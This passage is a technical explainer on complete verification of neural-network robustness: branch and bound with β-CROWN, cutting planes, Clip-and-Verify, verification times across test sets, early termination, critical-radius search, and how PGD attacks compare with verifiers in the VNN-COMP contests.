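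Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 10^90 combinations of active and inactive states, yet the verifier proved several properties. It considers a ReLU's two states separately only when it has to, and for many ReLUs it never had to. They also observed that when a general-purpose solver enumerates the combinations, the number of cases does grow exponentially in practice, which limits that approach to very small networks. The search method therefore strongly affects which networks can be verified, although no method is known to be fast on every network.

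### Branch and bound

CROWN-type verifiers search by branch and bound. As Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence, α,β-CROWN first runs PGD, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation alone, and starts branching only if both fail. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose an unstable neuron with input y and split the problem into two cases, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0. In each case the neuron's ReLU is exactly linear, so it no longer needs an approximation.
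2. Compute a new lower bound on the margin in each case.
3. Discard every case whose bound is positive.
4. Look for a counterexample in the cases that remain. One quick way, which Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) use in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, is to run the network at the corner of the box where the linear bound is smallest.
5. Split the remaining cases on further neurons, until none is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

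The smallest bound among the open cases is always a valid lower bound for the whole problem, so even a search that runs out of time usually gives a tighter bound than the first pass.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the procedure at work. Its margin is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

with both inputs between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound was −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5.

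Split on the first neuron. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, its ReLU is zero, and only the second needs its upper line, (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. The bound becomes

$$f \ge 1.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) \ge 0.5,$$

which settles this case at once. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x₁ + x₂, and

$$f \ge 2.5 - (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) - 1 = 1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 \ge -0.5.$$

The minimum is at the corner (1, 1). The second neuron's input is 0 there, so its ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 1. Splitting on the second neuron removes that error.

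| Case | Lower bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.5 | Split on the first neuron |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Discard, proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.5 | Split on the second neuron |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Discard, proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | Discard, proved |

The proof took five bound computations and ended with three settled cases, the leaves of the search tree. Splitting both neurons everywhere would have given four leaves and seven computations. With k unstable neurons, a full tree has 2^k leaves and 2^(k+1) − 1 computations. When a case is settled early, after d splits, the verifier can skip the subtree below it, which would have had up to 2^(k−d) leaves.

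The order of the splits therefore matters. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much splitting on each neuron would raise the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), runs bound propagation on each of the few neurons with the highest estimates before choosing one.

A verifier can also split the input box. This works well for controllers with a few inputs, but halving each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates once would produce 2^3072 boxes, so for images, verifiers split on neurons instead.

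### Split constraints in the backward pass

In the two-neuron example, the program could minimise each linear expression over the whole box and ignore the condition that defined the case. That doesn't work for the margin g = 0.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the same box. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, g equals 0.5 + x₁ + x₂, whose minimum over the whole box is −1.5, at the point (−1, −1), which is outside the case. This bound is worse than the one before the split, when a horizontal lower line under the ReLU would have given 0.5.

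β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, brings the condition back in as a penalty. Let y = x₁ + x₂. Since y ≥ 0 throughout the case, subtracting βy for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid bound:

$$g \ge 0.5 + (1 - \beta)(x_1 + x_2) \ge 0.5 - 2|1 - \beta|.$$

Setting β = 1 gives 0.5, the true minimum. For a case with y ≤ 0, the program adds βy instead. In the notation of the previous section, one round of the backward pass changes from aDW to

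$$(aD + \beta S)\,W,$$

where β now holds one multiplier per neuron and S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron split to the positive side, +1 for each neuron split to the negative side, and 0 elsewhere. With every multiplier at zero, this is CROWN again, and for fixed multipliers a pass takes the same order of work. The verifier tunes β by gradient steps together with the slopes α. Wang and colleagues proved that α-CROWN's equivalence with linear programming for fixed hidden limits still holds when both methods include the split conditions.

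The multipliers also let the verifier discard cases that contain no inputs. Suppose one neuron has input y and another has input y − 1. No input makes the first negative and the second positive, but bound propagation without split conditions can't detect this and may return a negative bound for that case. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is not complete, because it can split on every neuron and still not reach an answer. They switched to a linear-programming solver once 12,000 cases were open. With equal multipliers β on the two neurons, β-CROWN adds βy − β(y − 1) = β to the bound. Increasing β therefore eventually makes the bound positive, and the verifier discards the case.

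Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network called Deep, with a limit of one hour each.

| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Average number of cases | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 401 | 2,751 s |
| Tuned slopes, no split conditions | BaBSR | 2,455 | 106 s |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 205 | 6.1 s |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 41 | 5.7 s |

With the same splitting rule, adding the split conditions cut the number of cases by a factor of twelve. The better splitting rule cut it by another factor of five but saved little time, presumably because with so few cases left, most of the time is spent on work before the first split. The count of 401 for linear programming is too low because that verifier ran out of time on 39 of the properties.

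### What running cases in parallel can buy

The linear-programming verifier took about seven seconds per case. Much of β-CROWN's speed advantage comes from the GPU, which can bound many cases in one batch because they are independent. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used batches of 200 to 400 in 2021. In 2026, Li and colleagues described batches of tens of thousands for problems where the verifier splits the input box. On Base, another of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN processed an average of 208,018 cases in 118 seconds, or roughly 1,800 per second.

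At 1,800 cases per second, checking all 2^k leaves of a full tree would take about ten minutes for k = 20 unstable neurons, a week for 30 and 19 years for 40. A GPU a thousand times faster could handle only ten more neurons in the same time. Real problems can have 800 or more unstable neurons, so a proof is feasible only if nearly all of the tree closes early. Researchers have therefore worked to tighten the bounds so that cases close after fewer splits.

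### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that tightens the approximation without excluding any possible counterexample. In the two-neuron example, the ReLU outputs z₁ and z₂ never add up to more than 2, although their upper lines allow a total of 3. Adding the inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 gives f ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 without splitting. Finding such inequalities without already knowing the answer is the hard part.

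*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which can include any set of linear inequalities in bound propagation. It gets these inequalities, called cuts, from a mixed-integer programming solver, a general-purpose program for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities. Zhou, Brix and colleagues point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) that such a solver may not return a single cut for a large network before the time limit.

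Their own method, BICCOS, derives cuts from cases that the search has already settled. Let p be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any remaining counterexample must satisfy

$$p_1 + p_3 \ge 1.$$

The approximation lets each p take any value between 0 and 1, so this inequality can tighten bounds elsewhere in the tree, even where the search has not yet split on either neuron. A cut that involves fewer neurons excludes more, so BICCOS also tests whether the proof still works without some of the splits. Before the main search, it grows many shallow trees to collect cuts. Zhou and colleagues report hundreds of useful cuts per problem and gains on image classifiers too large for the solver-based method.

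Neither kind of cut directly updates the limits on hidden neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifiers usually compute those limits once, for the whole box, then tighten only the bound on the output. This lets them process thousands of cases per second, because each tuning step needs a backward pass only for the output and not for every neuron. The drawback is that deep in the tree, where a case covers only a small part of the box, the verifier still uses limits computed for the whole box.

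Clip-and-Verify updates the hidden neurons' bounds without a new full pass. Suppose a split adds the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 on the box where both inputs range from −1 to 1. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0, and the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. The verifier has stored a linear bound for every hidden neuron and only has to evaluate it again over the smaller box. For a neuron with input 2x₁ + x₂, the lower limit rises from −3 to 0. A second variant takes more computation and minimises each neuron's linear bound subject to the condition, which here gives the exact lower limit of 1.

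On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all limits can take 10 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds for the shortcut. The variant that needs more computation took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear-programming solver took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy. In some instances, Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of cases by 96%, a factor of 25, which is equivalent to between four and five levels of a full tree. Its developers added it to α,β-CROWN for the 2025 contest. According to their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it more than halved the time needed to prove that neural controllers are stable.

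### What makes an input slow to verify

The time to verify one input is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. The network's size affects the time per case, while the number of cases depends on how many neurons are unstable and how far the bound is below zero.

Loose bounds can greatly increase the number of cases a verifier must check. As a rough example, suppose the first bound is −1 and every split raises it by 0.05 in both branches. The search then needs 20 levels to bring the bound to zero, which produces about a million cases. If better bounds start at −0.5, it needs 10 levels and about a thousand cases. In this example, halving the initial distance from zero reduces the number of cases to its square root.

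The inputs that take longest to verify therefore tend to be those whose true margin is barely positive. In the two-neuron example, CROWN proves robustness in one pass for any radius below 0.833. Above 1.25, a single run of the network at (ε, 0) gives a counterexample. The verifier needs to split only for radii between these two values.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. With 3 × 3 filters and 32 input channels, the convolutional layer of 32,768 neurons from the previous section has only 9,248 parameters, yet any of its neurons may be unstable. In Wang and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, β-CROWN averaged 102 seconds per image on a network with five layers of 100 neurons and proved robustness for 69.9% of images, against an attack-based upper limit of 84.2%. On the far larger convolutional network ConvBig, it averaged 3.1 seconds and proved robustness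 for 79.3%, against an upper limit of 80.4%. The two networks also differ in training and radius, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it shows that other factors can outweigh it.

Wider networks tend to be harder to verify because they have more neurons that could be unstable. Ferrari and colleagues explain that each split also helps less on larger networks, since it removes only one of many approximations. They propose spending more time on each case. Their verifier adds constraints that link several neurons at once, and they report gains in certified accuracy of up to 28% on challenging networks. Spending more time does not always prove more images robust, however. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with a much slower method based on semidefinite programming, whose bounds can be tighter than linear ones. On one digit classifier, the slower method took more than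 20 hours per image and proved 43.4% of images robust, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds.

The effect of the radius is easiest to see in the first layer. A neuron there with weights w and input y(x) at the centre of the box has limits y(x) ± ε Σ|wᵢ|, so it is unstable exactly when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{|y(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

If this ratio is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 across 1,000 neurons, ten of them are unstable at radius 0.002, which allows at most 1,024 cases. At radius 0.004, twenty are unstable, which allows at most about a million. Doubling the radius therefore squares the worst-case number of cases. The actual number can be lower, depending on how early the verifier resolves them.

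Training affects how many neurons are unstable at a given radius. A network has fewer unstable neurons if its weights are smaller or its neuron inputs are further from zero, and narrower limits in one layer lead to narrower limits in the next. Unlike ordinary training, training for provable robustness encourages these properties. Ferrari and colleagues found branch and bound least effective on large networks trained in the ordinary way.

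## Verification times over whole test sets

Designers of competition benchmarks often select difficult problems, so times on those problems don't reliably show how long a randomly drawn input takes. Running a verifier on every image in a test set gives a better estimate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University did this for six networks while preparing the Challenging Certified Training benchmark for the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues published the results.

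### Six networks and 60,000 queries

Kaulen trained six convolutional classifiers for provable robustness, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the other two classify images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each uses CNN-7, the standard design in research on training for provable robustness, or a widened version of it. The last column shows the number of timeouts multiplied by 1,000 seconds.

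| Network | Dataset and radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy | Timeouts | Hours spent on timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | 658 (6.58%) | 183 |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.28% | 85.37% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 398 |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% | 57.19% | 134 (1.34%) | 37 |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.60% | 57.74% | 132 (1.32%) | 37 |
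| CNN-7 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% | 41.21% | 236 (2.36%) | 66 |
| Wide CNN-7 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.35% | 41.89% | 401 (4.01%) | 111 |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they took about 832 hours, or nearly five weeks if one machine ran them one after another. The other 57,006 queries took additional time. The wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 accounts for almost half of the 832 hours. Its timeouts add an average of 143 seconds per image, compared with 13 seconds for the networks at radius 8/255.

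The timeouts also leave the true robust accuracy uncertain. For the wide network at 2/255, it could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, a range of more than 14 percentage points. For the two networks at 8/255, the range is only about 1.3 points. If the 10,000 images were a random sample, sampling error would add only about one point either way, so most of the uncertainty for the wide network at 2/255 comes from the time limit.

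These rates describe whole test sets. For the competition, Kaulen sampled ten images per network, deliberately including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of those 60 problems and left 37% unresolved, compared with 5% in the full runs. The competition also allowed less time per problem, six minutes on average.

### Why a larger radius can leave fewer timeouts

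The networks at 8/255 had the fewest timeouts, even though quadrupling the radius makes more neurons unstable in any given network. This is partly because the property is easy to disprove for more of their inputs. The property includes the true label, so a misclassified image is its own counterexample, and one run of the network is enough to show this. Subtracting the published percentages gives the outcomes for the CIFAR-10 networks, assuming that every query that didn't time out ended in a proof or a counterexample.

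| Network | Misclassified | Classified correctly but not robust | Proved robust | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 16.46% | 10.92% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 14.63% | 10.76% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 42.81% | 20.36% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 42.26% | 21.82% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, over 60% of the images are misclassified or have a known counterexample, compared with about a quarter at 2/255. This can't explain the whole difference, because among the images with no known counterexample, the verifier left 19% unresolved for the wide network and 9% for the narrower one at 2/255, but under 4% for either at 8/255.

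The rest of the difference probably comes from training. Kaulen tested each network at the radius it was trained for, so the table compares different networks and does not show the effect of increasing the radius for a single network. A first-layer neuron is stable when its input at the centre of the box is large enough relative to its weights. To keep the same neurons stable at four times the radius, training has to make that ratio four times as large. This makes the network easier to verify but limits how well it can fit the data, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy from about 84% to 57%.

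### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training against PGD lowers the loss at the worst point that an attack finds in the box. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole box, computed by bound propagation. This bound falls as the verifier can guarantee larger margins, so certified training tends to produce networks that are robust and have tight bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos note that the best current methods rely on IBP, even though its bounds are loose.

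Kaulen trained the six networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes the two objectives:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{IBP}} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{PGD}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Training uses PGD attacks when λ = 0 and only the IBP bound when λ = 1. A larger λ usually makes the network easier to verify but less accurate on unaltered images.

SABR, a related method, uses PGD to find a damaging point and applies IBP to a small box around it. For the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, IBP on the full box of radius 1 gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin, although the true minimum is 0.5. On a box of radius 0.25 centred at (0.75, 0), both neuron inputs lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so IBP gives 2.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 = 0. This bound is much closer to the true minimum, which occurs on the edge of the full box that the small box touches. Because the small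 box does not cover the rest of the full box, the bound can guide training but cannot prove robustness over the full box.

Each method can produce many balances between accuracy and certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that researchers should compare all the best balances, known as the Pareto front, rather than one chosen network per method. A network is on the front if no other network does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They ran 300 training trials for each method on each benchmark to find the front.

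Running a complete verifier on every trial would have taken far too long. If each of 300 networks had as many timeouts as the narrower CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the timeouts alone would take about 55,000 hours, or more than six years on one machine. The trials were therefore ranked by what incomplete verifiers could prove, with IBP tried first and slower methods used only if it failed. α,β-CROWN was run only on the networks that ranked best. If there were more than five of these, it was run on one from each group with near-identical results.

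The fronts show smaller differences between methods than earlier papers had claimed. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR generally had the best accuracy on unaltered images, while MTL-IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, where there has been little progress, the older methods IBP and CROWN-IBP also contributed to the combined front. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, had also found that much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappears when the older ones are tuned as carefully.

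The main experiments followed the common but problematic practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test set. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings using separate images, every front was worse. The proofs for individual test images remain valid either way, but choosing settings on the test set makes the share of images proved robust an optimistic estimate for new images.

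### A few inputs take most of the time

Verification time varies widely between inputs, which the average does not show. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) reports the number of inputs solved and the total running time on eleven benchmarks. Each run of α,β-CROWN used one H100 GPU, with a limit of 600 seconds per input. The table covers six of the benchmarks, and its last two columns assume that every unsolved input used the full 600 seconds.

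| Benchmark | Inputs | Solved | GPU hours | Share of time on unsolved inputs | Average per solved input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 2B, CIFAR-10 | 703 | 619 | 15.16 | 92% | 7 s |
| Marabou, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 193 | 51.73 | 99% | 11 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 24.73 | 94% | 16 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 421 | 14.63 | 90% | 13 s |
| 8 × 100, digits | 947 | 767 | 41.32 | 73% | 53 s |
| 5 × 100, digits | 960 | 868 | 31.44 | 49% | 67 s |

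The ResNet 2B row is the most useful for estimating how long a random input takes to verify, because its inputs are all the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in the test set. The verifier solved 88% of them in a little over an hour in total, then spent 14 hours on the remaining 84 without reaching an answer. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet rows contain only inputs that an attack and a single round of bound propagation did not settle, so they overstate how often a random input times out.

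The last two columns assume that each unsolved input ran for the full 600 seconds, which is only approximately true. For Conv Big, another digit classifier, 11 unsolved inputs at 600 seconds each would take 1.8 hours, but the recorded total is 1.5 hours, so some of those runs must have ended early.

Branch and bound tends to produce this pattern because each extra level of splitting can double the number of cases. If the depths that different inputs need are spread fairly evenly, about as many inputs will finish between 10 and 100 seconds as between 100 and 1,000 seconds, though the later group will take ten times as long. Raising the time limit tenfold would then settle one more group of about the same size, but the verifier would spend ten times as long on every input that stays unresolved. On the Marabou benchmark, the three verifiers in the study each solved only 11 to 15 inputs after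 the first ten seconds. They solved the others very quickly or not at all.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tested how much their conclusions depended on the long runs. When they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the Pareto fronts stayed the same. At radius 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for the MTL-IBP networks and from 1,585 to 227 hours for the SABR networks. These are about sixfold and sevenfold reductions, although the paper's text describes the saving as more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was needed to get the same fronts.

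The two MTL-IBP totals imply that between 4,412 and 7,488 queries originally ran past 100 seconds. Lowering the limit saved 1,103 hours, and at most 900 seconds per slow query, which gives the lower bound. Each slow query still used 100 seconds of the remaining 208 hours, which gives the upper bound. The slow queries took at least 93% of the original 1,311 hours.

A short limit is therefore enough to compare training methods on these benchmarks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify and stop raising time limits to prove a few more inputs robust. A shorter limit does not help someone who needs an answer for one particular input that is slow to check.

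### Stopping runs that will not finish

After 100 seconds, a verifier is close to an answer on some slow inputs and making no progress on others, but a fixed limit gives both the same time. Kaulen, König and Hoos trained a classifier to tell them apart. Every ten seconds, the classifier predicts from the state of the search whether the verifier will finish before the limit. If it is at least 99% confident that the verifier won't, the run stops and the input counts as unresolved.

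The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Some of its features describe the problem before branching starts, such as the first lower bound on the margin, the smallest margin an attack found and the number of unstable neurons. Others track the search, such as the number of cases, the share already settled and the current lower bound.

For α,β-CROWN, the number of cases and the current lower bound were the most informative features overall. The number of unstable neurons mattered little, even though it determines the worst-case size of the search tree. The researchers suspect this is because the verifier could never explore the full tree within 600 seconds.

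Across three verifiers and all benchmarks, early stopping cut running time by an average of 64%. For α,β-CROWN alone, total time across the eleven benchmarks fell from 326 to 71 GPU hours, with 17 of the 5,785 solved inputs lost. On ResNet 2B, the time fell from 15.16 to 4.30 hours with no solved inputs lost. The worst result was on Conv Small, a digit-recognition network on which the verifier had left one input unsolved. Early stopping saved about a quarter of an hour but lost ten solved inputs, probably because the early-stopping classifier had almost no examples of timeouts to learn from.

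Lowering the confidence threshold saves more time but loses more answers.

| Confidence needed to stop | GPU hours for α,β-CROWN | Solved inputs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 326 | 0 |
| 99% | 71 | 17 |
| 90% | 49 | 41 |
| 50% | 35 | 160 |

These savings leave out the time needed to collect training data. The researchers simulated early stopping on runs they had already completed, training each classifier on four fifths of a benchmark's inputs and testing it on the rest. Anyone applying the method to a new network must first run the verifier on some inputs up to the full time limit, so the method saves time mainly when many more inputs remain to be checked. Early stopping cannot produce a false proof, but the stopped inputs must count as unresolved, because leaving them out of the total would make the network look more robust than the evidence shows.

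Predicting the exact running time proved harder. The researchers trained a second model to do so after the first ten seconds, but judged its results too unreliable across benchmarks for practical use. The total time for a sample is therefore easier to estimate from a measured average than from predictions for individual inputs.

### Configuring the verifier

α,β-CROWN has many settings, including the splitting rule, the number of tuning steps and when to call a general-purpose solver. The last choice helps explain the two digit classifiers with high averages in the table of running times. For those networks, the competition settings give up to 240 of the 600 seconds to mixed-integer programming before the verifier relies on its own search.

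Finding good settings by hand takes expertise. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cite a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos, *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN*, which uses an automatic search instead. Ladner and colleagues say the minimal baseline SuperSimple was included in the competition partly because advanced verifiers are hard to configure.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested a new splitting rule in α,β-CROWN, using it for the first one, five or ten splits before switching to filtered smart branching, which was described earlier under branch and bound. On each of six benchmarks, the new rule solved more problems or took less time than filtered smart branching alone. The number of early splits mattered little, since all three versions solved 413 problems and their average times differed only slightly.

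### Searching for the largest safe radius

All the runs so far test whether each input is robust at a fixed radius. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead look for each input's critical radius, the largest radius at which the network is still robust. Knowing this for every input gives the true robust accuracy at every radius. It can also distinguish two networks that score the same at one radius but differ in how much further their inputs can move before the prediction changes.

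A program can find the critical radius by binary search, because a proof at one radius covers all smaller radii and a counterexample at one radius rules out all larger ones. With 100 candidate radii, binary search needs up to seven queries per input. A test set of 10,000 images therefore needs up to 70,000 queries, compared with 10,000 for a single radius.

The running time can increase more than sevenfold because the search moves towards the radii that are hardest to check. In the two-neuron example, CROWN proves robustness in one pass below radius 0.833, and there are counterexamples above 1.25. A search between 0 and 1.6 might try 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3. One pass of CROWN settles the first query, and counterexamples settle the last two. The query at 1.2 needs branch and bound because the true margin there is only 0.1. On a large network, such a query may time out, leaving no result for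 choosing whether to try a larger or smaller radius next.

Bosman and colleagues reduce this problem by checking several radii in parallel, a method called k-binary search. If the verifier finds a counterexample at a small radius, the program can cancel every query at a larger one, including any that are stuck. Each round of k queries divides the remaining range into k + 1 parts, so N candidate radii need about

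$$\frac{\log(N + 1)}{\log(k + 1)}$$

rounds. With 100 candidates and three queries at a time, this comes to four rounds instead of seven. Those rounds may involve up to 12 queries, however, so the method can shorten the wait while increasing the total amount of computation. If timeouts remain, the search gives only a lower limit on the critical radius.

The researchers applied the method to 12 fully connected digit classifiers that had appeared in earlier verification studies. For 11 of them, a statistical test was consistent with a log-normal distribution of critical radii, meaning that the logarithms follow a bell curve. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those logarithms, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the share of inputs robust at radius ε is

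$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \varepsilon - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

For example, if the median critical radius is 0.02 and σ = 0.5, about 92% of inputs would be robust at radius 0.01. Such a formula could replace many queries, but it is least reliable for inputs with very small critical radii, because a sample contains few of them to test the fit. The researchers also found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images.

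The log-normal pattern did not hold for most networks trained against attacks. That training generally increased the critical radii but also the computation needed to verify the networks, whereas certified training aims to reduce that computation. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to produce reliable distributions for convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images or German traffic signs.

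## Attacks and verifiers run on the same inputs

An attack's running time is known in advance because the user sets the number of steps, whereas a verifier's running time on a given input is hard to predict. The 2026 contest and several recent studies ran both kinds of tool on the same inputs, which shows how much time an attack saves and how many non-robust inputs it misses.

### What a thorough attack costs

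PGD with T steps and R restarts runs the network forwards and backwards at most T × R times. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward one, so

$$\text{cost} \;\le\; T \times R \times (\text{one forward pass} + \text{one backward pass}) \;\approx\; 2TR \text{ network runs}.$$

Ladner and colleagues describe a contest benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers with the same type of architecture as language models. Its designers removed every image on which the PGD attack, run with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* used one attack during training and a much more intensive one to test the result.

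| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Cost in network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SoundnessBench*, during training | up to 150 | up to 150 | 45,000 |
| Contest filter | 100 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| *SoundnessBench*, final test | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |

A full CROWN pass takes roughly one network run per neuron. For the CIFAR-10 network with 3,010 neurons discussed earlier, the contest's filter therefore takes about 66 times as much arithmetic as a CROWN pass. Attacking 50 robust images with the filter takes five million forward and backward passes, as many as training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

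The attack is still easy to run. Restarts are independent, so a GPU can process all 1,000 together, and only the 100 steps within each restart have to run in sequence. The attack also stops at the first counterexample, so it runs in full only on inputs where it finds none.

More restarts bring limited benefits. If a single restart finds a counterexample with probability q, then R restarts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^R. With 1,000 restarts, the probability of missing it is 0.004% for q = 1%, 37% for q = 0.1%, and 99.9% for q = one in a million. Adding more restarts therefore helps little when q is 1%, because the attack almost always succeeds already, or when q is one in a million, because it would still usually fail.

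### How far a baseline without branching gets

SuperSimple, the contest's minimal baseline, runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, but never branches. It found about 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but just over a quarter as many proofs. These totals combine 24 very different benchmarks, which the table separates into groups.

| Benchmarks | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
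|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (small sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| Certified Training, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 79 | 82 | 0 | 293 |
| SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench | 34 | 95 | 42 | 64 |
| Ten others | 232 | 248 | 341 | 832 |
| Eight on which SuperSimple solved nothing | 0 | 95 | 0 | 375 |

SuperSimple found 175 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. Eight benchmarks on which it solved nothing account for 95 of the gap (Ladner and colleagues say it took part in only 17 of the 24). SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, whose networks were built to test verifiers, account for another 61. On the remaining 14 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 98% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (973 against 992), but only a third as many proofs. Without safeNLP, which supplies most of the counterexamples, it still found 94% as many counterexamples.

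The gap in proofs is partly due to hardware and to which images the benchmarks include. SuperSimple ran on 64 processor cores without a GPU, which slows bound propagation considerably. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks also leave out images that plain CROWN can prove robust, so a tool that never branches was bound to do badly on them. Some proofs are easy, though, and on a benchmark of malware classifiers SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

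SuperSimple also returned 14 incorrect results, all on SAT ReLU. A failed attack or a loose bound should only produce "unknown", so these errors must come from the implementation or from rounding. Rounding is plausible because the answer on this benchmark depends on whether an output reaches exactly 1.

The published times for individual problems show the same contrast. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN typically took about one second to find a counterexample and 19 seconds to complete a proof. SuperSimple usually found the same counterexamples in 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, without a GPU. On two problems from the Certified Training benchmark, SuperSimple found a counterexample in under two seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 39 and 56 seconds. α,β-CROWN took up to 490 seconds to complete proofs on that benchmark.

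Counterexamples are sometimes hard to find. One benchmark consists of traffic-sign classifiers that reduce intermediate values to +1 or −1. The function that does this is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is of little use in guiding an attack. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, while the next two contest entrants, the verifiers Vibecheck and PyRAT, found 22 and one. On most other benchmarks, the leading tools differ far more in how many properties they prove than in how many counterexamples they find.

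Much current research therefore aims to speed up proofs. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes a method that fixes each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, and runs a quick bounding pass each time. The pass may show that one neuron's state determines another's, for example that neuron 2 must be active whenever neuron 1 is. The verifier stores these implications and discards any later case that contradicts them, without computing a bound for it. Davis and Wu added the method to the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and report up to 34% more proofs.

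### Does running the attack first save time?

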